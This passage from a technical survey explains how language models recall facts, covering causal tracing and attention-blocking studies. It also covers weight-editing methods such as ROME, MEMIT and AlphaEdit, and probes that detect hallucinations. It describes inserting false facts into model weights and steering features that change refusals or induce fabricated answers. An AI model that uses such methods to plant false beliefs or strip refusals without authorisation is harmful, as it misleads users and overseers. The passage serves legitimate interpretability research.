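1. In the clean run, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0%.
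2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The probability fell to 8.5%.
3. In the third run, they restored one clean vector, at one position and layer, and recorded how far the probability recovered.

Repeating the third run for every position and layer produced a map of where a clean vector helped. The map had two peaks. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which was expected because the model produces its answer from the vector there. The other was in the middle layers at the subject's last token, such as "Needle".

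Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of attention or feed-forward blocks to see which components mattered at each site. Restoring a single block's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring blocks at a time.

| Restored from the clean run | Position | Recovery in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector at layer 15 | last subject token | 8.7 |
| Ten feed-forward blocks around layer 17 | last subject token | 6.6 |
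| Ten attention blocks | last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention blocks around layer 32 | last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

In another test, Meng and colleagues held the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one in a higher layer still did. This makes sense if a low-layer vector only identifies the subject, and the middle feed-forward blocks have to add the facts about it. They proposed that later attention layers copy this information to the end of the prompt.

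Sometimes an earlier subject token is decisive instead of the last one. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric".

### How much depends on the noise and the wording?

Meng and colleagues got a similar map when they drew the noise from two other distributions or also corrupted the token after the subject. Much weaker noise lowered the answer's probability too little to measure any recovery. But all these variants use noise. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a different one, the peak in the feed-forward blocks hardly stood out, as described earlier.

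The peak can also move when only the wording changes. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in GPT-2 XL using three phrasings, and the peak was at layers 16, 12 and 20. For two phrasings about the Space Needle, it was at layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but they are a reason not to assume that the peak shows where a fact is stored.

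### From subject to attribute in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the same process without noise. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights. Their account has three steps:

1. Early and middle feed-forward blocks enrich the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
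2. Information about the relation reaches the last position.
3. Attention heads in later layers use it to extract the right attribute from the subject's representation.

The evidence for the order comes from blocking attention. Geva and colleagues set the attention scores from the last position to chosen earlier tokens to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes those attention weights 0. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers.

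To study enrichment, they applied the unembedding to the vector at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose from 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings to almost 50% in the upper layers. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks to zero at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

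To test for extraction, they checked whether the top token in an attention block's output at the last position was the model's final answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, but for only 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the readout of the subject's vector, so the heads don't simply copy whatever is strongest there.

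Some of the knowledge seems to be in the attention heads' weights. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, some head's output-value matrix mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Lv and colleagues found such a head for capital cities in GPT-2 small. This complicates the idea that models store facts only in feed-forward blocks, which matters for attempts to rewrite those facts.

The account has gaps. Almost a third of the prompts showed no extraction by attention, and the vocabulary readouts are least reliable in early layers. Blocking attention in some layers doesn't remove information that earlier layers already moved between positions.

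### Several sources of partial evidence

*Summing Up the Facts*, which mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, found that several components each contribute part of the answer in the third step, rather than one head looking it up. For a prompt like "The Colosseum is in the country of", suppose some heads read the subject and add 2 to the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", while others read the relation and add 2 to both "Italy" and "Spain". Neither group alone puts "Italy" ahead of both alternatives, but together they add 4 to "Italy" and only 2 each to "Rome" and "Spain".

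The researchers split each head's direct logit attribution by the tokens it attends to in order to tell the groups apart. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's, and a relation head if the reverse held. One subject head raised "basketball" even on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. Feed-forward blocks also raise many answers of the right kind.

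This suggests another reading of the blocked-attention result. Later heads may use some information from the relation tokens to select what to extract, as Geva and colleagues propose, but some of it may directly raise the scores of all countries. Blocking attention to these tokens would lower the answer's probability in both cases.

### When one linear map is enough

For some relations, a single linear map can replace everything the model does between the enriched subject and the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated the final vector $o$ from the subject's vector $s$ in a middle layer:

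$$o \approx \beta\,sW + b$$

$W$ is the average Jacobian of $o$ with respect to $s$ over eight examples of the relation, and $b$ is the average of what remains. This resembles the Jacobian lens but covers one relation at a time. The factor $\beta$ compensates for $W$'s tendency to underestimate how much the output changes.

They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and counted how often the map gave the same first token as the full model. The two agreed for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations. The map failed on some other relations that GPT-J recalls accurately. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers for more than 6% of them.

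The variation persists in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found agreement of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They could largely predict which relations the linear map would work for without using the relation itself. They built a lens from the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" and measured how highly the lens ranked the model's answer. Over 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the linear map's success. A relation therefore seems easy to decode linearly if its answer is already prominent in the subject's representation, as capitals are for countries.

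Checking only the first token of each answer can make the map look more accurate than it is. When the model was asked where people studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects, so a map can score well without identifying the institution.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

A false statement in the prompt doesn't necessarily remove the fact from the subject's representation. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. The model's top answer was true in 2% of 11,891 cases. When they applied the linear map to the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

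The competition between the two answers takes place partly in attention heads. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses prompts that, for example, state "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for Poland's capital. Pairing 248 countries and territories with each other's capitals gave 62,992 prompts. Direct logit attribution showed which heads favoured "London" over "Warsaw". In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers chose head 7 of layer 15 as a memory head and head 14 of layer 19 as a context head.

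Multiplying a head's value vectors by a number $\alpha$ scales its output by the same factor. With $\alpha = -0.7$ for the memory head, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4% of the time. Scaling the context head had weaker effects, and it was harder to make the model give the memorised city. A negative $\alpha$ reverses a head's effect, so a head that favoured "Warsaw" over "London" by 2 units would now favour "London" by 1.4. The experiment shows that the memory head can control the answer, but not that it determines the answer in an ordinary run.

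In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the behavioural part of the study with 31 models, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3. Larger models still relied more on memory overall. Yu and colleagues had also found that models rely more on memory for countries that appear often in the training data. This effect held in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), however, found less reliance on context for more popular facts in all five models it tested, in settings that also drew on the model's own knowledge.

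The wording of the question mattered more than either factor. In Qwen3-14B, rewording it shifted the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, so results from a single template can't establish how much a model relies on its context.

The labels for individual heads have proved less reliable. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which memory and context heads could switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. A direction may control the model's choice between context and prior knowledge better than a head does. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work by Minder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make this choice and found a single direction in one layer that continuously adjusts how much the model relies on each source.

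### Facts that take two steps

The three-step account describes a single lookup. Completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" seems to need two, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so the early layers have no Texas token to enrich. The second lookup needs the result of the first, so it has to use weights in later layers. A model that stored the capital of Texas only in layers before the first lookup finishes could complete "The capital of Texas is", but it could complete the longer prompt only with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. This is a problem for Meng and colleagues' conjecture that a model could store a fact equally well in any middle feed-forward block.

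The interventions on Claude models described earlier support this order, although swapping the unspoken step often failed to produce the matching answer. Some failures may come from shortcuts like the direct route from Dallas to "Austin", which would still work after the swap. If the model first writes "Texas", that word becomes an input token, and one-step recall can start again from the first layer.

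### Do newer models recall facts the same way?

Evidence from several model families supports the enrichment of the last subject token, but the components that do the enriching seem to vary. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models, testing each on 100 facts it knew. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward blocks at the last subject token helped most, as in the original study. In Qwen models, restoring early attention blocks helped more. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern as Qwen, but it is a Qwen model with further training, so it isn't independent evidence.

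A second test didn't confirm the Qwen result. When Choe and colleagues held the early attention outputs at their corrupted values, the recovery hardly changed. They suspected this intervention was too weak, so they instead set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the top 50 tokens in the model's output were related to the subject. This test again pointed to attention.

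Even so, the result doesn't show that Qwen stores facts in its attention weights. Early attention also has to combine the tokens of a name, for example by bringing "Space" to the position of "Needle". Restoring it may just give the feed-forward blocks an uncorrupted name to look up, and removing it may leave them with only part of the name. Meng and colleagues had already found that early attention played a larger role in GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, and suggested that models with fewer layers have to process the name within a layer or two.

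The evidence for late extraction is broader but less direct. In every model family that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the logit lens clearly separated the memorised answer from the one in the prompt only in the second half of the network. This fits late extraction, but the logit lens often recovers little from early layers anyway. Repeating the blocked-attention experiment on these models would be a stronger test.

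## Can a stored fact be rewritten in the weights?

Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and we want it to answer "Paris" instead. If a feed-forward block supplies the fact at the last token of the subject, as causal tracing suggests, changing one of the block's matrices should be enough. Researchers call such a targeted change model editing. Model editing could correct outdated facts without retraining, but Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) mainly to test their account of how models store facts.

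### Deriving the ROME edit

The second matrix of a feed-forward block, $W = W_{\text{out}}$, turns a vector of neuron activations $k$ into the block's output $kW$. Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as a separate memory, but Meng and colleagues treat the whole activation vector as one key and the whole output as its value. To store a new fact, they need a key $k$ for the subject, a value $v^*$ that produces the new answer, and a matrix $W'$ that maps $k$ to $v^*$.

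To get the key, they place short random texts before the subject, run the model on each, and average the neuron activations at the subject's last token. To get the value, they keep all weights fixed and replace the block's output at that token with a trainable vector. Gradient descent adjusts this vector until the model predicts "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

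The new matrix should change the outputs for other keys as little as possible. Let the rows of $K$ be keys collected from ordinary text, and let $C = K^\top K$, their covariance without subtracting the mean. If $W' = W + \Delta$, the outputs for these keys change by $K\Delta$, so the problem is to minimise

$$\|K\Delta\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta^\top C\,\Delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad k\Delta = v^* - kW$$

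At the minimum, $C\Delta = k^\top\mu$ for some row vector $\mu$ of Lagrange multipliers, so $\Delta = C^{-1}k^\top\mu$. Inserting this into the constraint gives $\mu$, and the edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{C^{-1}k^\top\,(v^* - kW)}{k\,C^{-1}k^\top}$$

The update is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one.

A two-dimensional example shows what the edit does. Let $C$ and $W$ be the identity matrix, $k=(1,1)$ and $v^*=(3,1)$. The old output for $k$ is $(1,1)$, so the output has to change by $(2,0)$, and

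$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,1)$ now returns $(3,1)$, as required. The key $(1,-1)$ is at a right angle to the edited key, so it still returns $(1,-1)$. But $(1,0)$, which overlaps with the edited key, now returns $(2,0)$ instead of $(1,0)$. An edit therefore also changes what the weights return for other subjects whose keys resemble the edited one.

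The covariance $C$ determines how much the edit changes the outputs for other keys. If ordinary keys vary more along the first coordinate, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the same edit changes the output for $(1,0)$ by only 0.4 instead of 1, but changes the output for the rarer direction $(0,1)$ by 1.6 instead of 1.

### Success, generalisation and locality

To test edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each with a false statement for the model to adopt. Success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same measure on paraphrases of the prompt. Locality, also called specificity, is how often the model still gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one for related subjects where the old answer is still right. The table shows results for single edits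 to GPT-2 XL, in percent.

| Method | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed many neighbouring facts, while constrained fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems. For example, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister, but its answer for the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, remained astronomy.

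These scores are easier to achieve than they sound because they compare the probabilities of only two answers. The unedited model already scores 22.2%, because it sometimes gives the new, false answer the higher probability. An edited model can score 100% without ever writing the new answer, if it gives some other token an even higher probability. Fifteen volunteers judged text generated after ROME edits to be more consistent with the new fact than text generated after constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

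An edit also works in only one direction. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, because the method takes its key from the subject, and the two sentences have different subjects.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as support for their account of storage. On average, edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best in the middle layers that causal tracing had also identified. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this match also holds for individual facts. If it does, editing layer 6 should work especially well for a fact that tracing locates in layer 6.

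"Does Localization Inform Editing?" took 652 facts known to GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. It measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability an edit achieved. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods usually change, but edits to the usual layers could still override them.

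Tracing may have had little variation left to explain. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% may reflect the difference between the last layer and the rest. But they report that their conclusion also held for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They found a relation between tracing results and editing success when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to recover the true answer. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did.

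The averages reported by Meng and colleagues are compatible with the results for individual facts. Middle layers may be a good place to edit in general, even if we can't use tracing to choose among them for a given fact. An edit also doesn't have to change the place where the old fact is stored, because a new value in the residual stream can outweigh the old fact while leaving it in the weights.

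An example from Benz and colleagues suggests that a model can reach an edited fact in a different way from a fact it learned in training. They edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, a token related to South Africa first appeared in the logit lens's top ten at layer 39. After the edit, the model gave the new answer, and "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24.

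### Many edits at once

ROME forces one key to return exactly the right value. MEMIT, the method from "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer", relaxes this requirement to a least-squares fit, which, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, allows a direct solution for a whole batch of edits. If the rows of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values, the update given by *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) becomes, in row-vector form,

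$$\Delta = (C + K_1^\top K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top\,(V_1 - K_1W)$$

where $C$ now includes a factor that sets how strongly to protect old outputs. With $C$ still the identity, the edit from the two-dimensional example makes $(1,1)$ return $(2.33,1)$ instead of $(3,1)$. The model adopts two thirds of the requested change, and the output for $(1,0)$ changes by 0.67 instead of 1.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, so no single matrix has to change as much. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 edits to this model took about nine hours.

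A covariance penalty only discourages changes to old outputs. *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a method of the same name that is meant to rule them out. It collects keys $K_0$ whose outputs should stay the same and computes a projection $P$ with $K_0P = 0$. Every update then has the form $P\Delta$, so

$$K_0(W + P\Delta) = K_0W$$

The space of updates that satisfy this is called the null space. Within it, AlphaEdit fits the new facts while penalising large updates and changes to the outputs for earlier edits. In the two-dimensional example, we can protect $(1,0)$ by allowing changes only to the second row of $W$. Without the penalties, the edited matrix has the rows $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$. It returns $(3,1)$ for the edited key and leaves the output for $(1,0)$ unchanged. But it now returns $(-1,-1)$ for $(1,-1)$, which ROME didn't affect. The guarantee covers only the protected keys. If we had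 also protected $(0,1)$, no edit would have been possible.

In real models, the guarantee is only approximate. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, explain that AlphaEdit estimates the null space from a finite sample of keys and includes directions in which these keys vary by less than a threshold. They also show that the constraint can fail when several institutions edit copies of a model separately and merge the updates. With a standard merging rule, edit success was 17.4 percentage points lower and locality 4.2 points lower than when one party made all the edits. Their own merging rule recovered most of the lost success and restored locality.

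Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, largely confirmed AlphaEdit's published results. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama 3 8B had a success score of 99.3% and a generalisation score of 93.4%, but its locality fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. This drop is consistent with the theorem, because a neighbouring subject can have a key similar to the edited one without being among the protected keys. But it shows that the theorem doesn't cover everything users may want preserved. Llama 3.2 1B, which the original paper had not tested, did worse on all three measures, with a locality of 60.0%.

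### The new fact without its consequences

Editing a fact should also change the answers that depend on it. If an edit gives a company a new chief executive, the model should give that company's slogan when asked for the slogan of the company this person leads. Researchers call these changes ripple effects, and often use "portability" for the share of such questions a model answers correctly.

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues measured portability in Qwen3-32B in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026). When the model answered directly, portability on realistic updates, such as new officeholders and company headquarters, was 3.0% for ROME, 3.6% for MEMIT and 4.3% for AlphaEdit. The table shows their results on a second dataset, MQuAKE-CF, whose edits are false statements. "Reasoned" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

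| Method | Success, direct | Success, reasoned | Portability, direct | Portability, reasoned | Locality, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 7.4% | 69.9% |
| MEMIT | 93.2% | 28.9% | 12.8% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 99.3% | 23.7% | 27.1% | 52.7% |

How ROME chooses $v^*$ probably explains part of the low portability. ROME trains this vector to make the model output a new answer right after the subject and relation, but the objective doesn't require later layers to be able to use that answer for a second lookup. Also, if a question never mentions the edited subject, the model may never compute the key that triggers the edit.

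The drop in success under reasoning is a serious problem, since many current models reason in text before they answer. The problem is worse when an edit inserts a false fact, because the model may detect a conflict with its existing knowledge. Gao and colleagues describe a model trained with a version of their own method that recalled a new fact in its reasoning, labeled it fictional and reverted to the old fact. But implausibility can't be the whole explanation, because even on the realistic updates, success with reasoning was only 5.3% for ROME and 17.5% for AlphaEdit.

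These comparisons come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and all edits were made to the same model, although ROME was designed for one edit at a time. But AlphaEdit was designed for many edits, and its gap between direct and reasoned answers is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

### When editing breaks the model

A single edit can damage a model. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. Earlier work had linked such failures to single-token subjects at the start of the prompt. Consistent with this, edits to "Sri Lanka", which has more than one token, and to "Germany" in the middle of a prompt caused no damage.

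This can happen because the formula for $W'$ divides by $k\,C^{-1}k^\top$, which makes the update huge if that denominator is far too small. In the China edit, the denominator and the size of the update were both off by three orders of magnitude. A corrected implementation, R-ROME, brought both back to normal, so this failure is avoidable.

Damage from long sequences of edits is harder to prevent. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time and found that locality declined steadily with both ROME and MEMIT. GPT-J also lost earlier edits under both methods, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

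The standard measures can miss even a complete collapse. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, applied 1,000 edits and then tested general knowledge with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing gives about 25%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.75% before editing. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to chance level:

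| Model and method | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 60.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA with strong settings | 61.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 27.50% |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 24.25% |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA with strong settings | 21.25% |

One of the three collapses occurred with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and doesn't first locate the fact. In all these runs, edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal, so an evaluation limited to these measures would not have detected the collapses.

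To save computation, Anand estimated the covariance from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000. This may have weakened the protection of old outputs and contributed to the failures of MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits and degraded only after about 5,000, when reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and the ability to refuse harmful requests declined. The number of edits a method can tolerate therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the settings.

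### Keeping long sequences stable

Batch editing holds up much better than sequential editing. On Llama 3 8B, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed within about 2,000 edits made in sequence, while a joint calculation still worked with 10,000. In practice, though, new facts arrive over time. Liu and colleagues therefore derived a sequential update that gives the same weights as editing all facts so far in one batch. With the weighting factors set to 1, it is

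$$A_{j+1} = A_j + k^\top k, \qquad W_{j+1} = W_j + A_{j+1}^{-1}k^\top\,(v - kW_j)$$

where $A_0 = C$, and $k$ and $v$ belong to the newest fact. The matrix $A$ accumulates the keys of all earlier edits, so the method doesn't have to store them individually. It also has to compute each key and value with the original weights, because the batch solution would have used those.

Liu and colleagues also prove upper limits on how large the edited weights can get. If a method ignores earlier edits, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. If it protects earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does, the limit grows with the logarithm of that number. For the batch-equivalent method, the limit stays constant. The proof assumes that keys and requested changes stay bounded, but this assumption can fail once a model starts to collapse.

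After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT had a success rate of 91.3% on CounterFact, and the model's MMLU score was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. This is a large improvement in stability, but generalisation was only 49.0% and locality 8.8%. These measures are stricter than the original ones, since success requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. Locality was already 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so the next 9,000 did little further harm. Measuring the harm done by the first 1,000 requires the unedited model's locality score.

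The equivalence with batch editing is exact only if the edits in different layers don't affect each other. Ordinary MEMIT doesn't meet this condition, because changing an early layer changes the keys in later ones. Liu and colleagues report that their method still works well when this condition isn't met. Other recent methods, including BetaEdit, EvoEdit and LOKI, refine AlphaEdit's null-space constraint for long sequences of edits.

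### Fine-tuning or a fact in the prompt

Fine-tuning did badly in the original comparison with ROME, but there the model was trained on only a single statement. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better when the model had to use a fact in reasoning. On their realistic updates, fine-tuning on paraphrased direct questions had a portability of 86.5% with direct answers, against 4.3% for AlphaEdit. Its weakness was still locality, which fell on MQuAKE-CF from 96.5% before editing to 52.7% after.

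Their own training method reduces this trade-off. They write a short background story around the new fact and have the model generate questions that require the fact as an intermediate step. One copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt, and they train a second copy to give the same answers, mostly without the story. When both the training answers and the test answers included written reasoning, portability on MQuAKE-CF was 83.0% and locality was 87.1%. The method takes much more computation per fact than solving for one matrix.

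Supplying the fact in the prompt leaves the weights alone, so it can't damage unrelated knowledge, and we can remove the fact at any time. It also works with any wording the model can process, and it can override a fact stored in the weights, as in the earlier experiments on conflicting prompts. But someone has to find the right fact for every question, the fact takes up space in the prompt, and the model may not treat it as true. When Gao and colleagues replaced the background stories with bare statements, the model's reasoning sometimes treated the new fact as something to accept only for the user's sake.

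Editing can also make a model worse at using facts in its prompt. Anand tested Qwen2.5-7B on unedited facts, giving it one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for each question. Accuracy was 59.2% before editing, 45.4% after 1,000 edits with MEMIT and 47.1% after a gentler form of LoRA that had left the MMLU score unchanged. The conflicting documents make this test harsher than ordinary use. But a system that combines edited weights with document search needs a test like this, because measures of edit success and general knowledge would not have revealed the loss.

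## Does a model's internal state reveal a hallucination?

Before anyone can correct a wrong fact, they have to notice that the model got it wrong. This is difficult because a hallucination can read as fluently as a true answer. If the activations behind the two differ, a probe could flag a doubtful answer without looking anything up. How well this works depends on the cause of the error, and at least three causes could leave different traces:

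- The model lacks the fact. Asked where an obscure person called Brenda Johnston was born, it might answer "Portland".
- The model has the fact but answers wrongly. It might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city that often appears near his name in the training data.
- The model departs from a text in its prompt. It might summarise a report correctly except for one figure that the report doesn't contain. This counts as a hallucination even if the figure happens to be true.

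The first two examples come from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that detectors mostly catch errors like the one about Johnston.

### Features for known and unknown names

A model could avoid inventing a birthplace for Johnston if something in its activations marked her name as unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for such a signal, mainly in Gemma 2. They prompted the models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

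For each SAE feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then picked the features with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, which excludes features that only recognise famous athletes, for example. The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

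These features affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Increasing the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types of entity. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Increasing the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, but it could cause a hallucination. For example, the model had declined to give a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. With the feature increased, it called him a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

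The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual-stream vector, so these effects may not reflect what the features do at ordinary strength. In a second test that avoids this problem, the researchers removed the unknown-name direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the model refused far less often. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. In the three-step account of factual recall, late attention heads extract an attribute from the subject's representation. In Gemma 2, these heads attended more to known names than unknown ones, and increasing the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names.

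Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a somewhat different mechanism in Claude. Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits this default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, recognising a familiar entity inhibits it. In Gemma 2 2B, declining seems to depend more on an active signal for unfamiliar names, since removing that signal made such a difference. In both accounts, a model could still hallucinate if it recognises a name but lacks the fact being asked for.

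To predict errors on individual questions, Ferrando and colleagues examined an older chat model, Gemma 2B, at one of the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. Excluding refusals, the best feature distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown matters, such as a fire whose cause was under investigation. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) also estimated the risk of hallucination from the question alone, and found that words in unfamiliar names influenced the estimate most.

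Even a clear internal signal may not stop the model from answering. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post on Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the model's representation of whether a question is answerable is separate from its tendency to decline.

### What a detector reads

Most detectors are ordinary probes trained on labelled answers. In a long answer, the choice of which token to probe matters. If the answer is "The city you are asking about is Paris, which lies on the Seine", the last token's internal state may contain little information about whether "Paris" is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), by Orgad and colleagues, therefore uses a separate algorithm to find the exact answer within the response. The paper considers the first and last tokens of the exact answer, and the tokens immediately before and after it. *Robust Hallucination Detection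 in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) instead trains the detector both to choose the tokens and to classify them.

A long biography can contain dozens of claims, so a single label for the whole text isn't very useful. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), by Obeso and colleagues, labels each entity in the text, such as a name or a date, as supported or hallucinated. Entities with insufficient evidence count as hallucinated. The probe reads an intermediate layer and gives every token a probability $p_i$ of belonging to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is its highest token probability:

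$$p_{\text{entity}} = \max_{i\,\in\,\text{entity}} p_i$$

If the three tokens of a name score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the name gets the maximum, 0.8. Part of the training loss also uses the maximum, because often only one or two tokens carry the signal. The probe can score tokens while the model is still generating text.

There is no standard layer to read for signs of hallucination. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found the best results at layers 14, 16 and 18 in three models of about 7 billion weights. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) found that, for readings taken after an answer in three Qwen3 models, the best layers were typically between 68% and 89% of the way through the model.

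### Semantic entropy and the problem of supplied answers

Methods that use only the model's output are the natural comparison. The best known is semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

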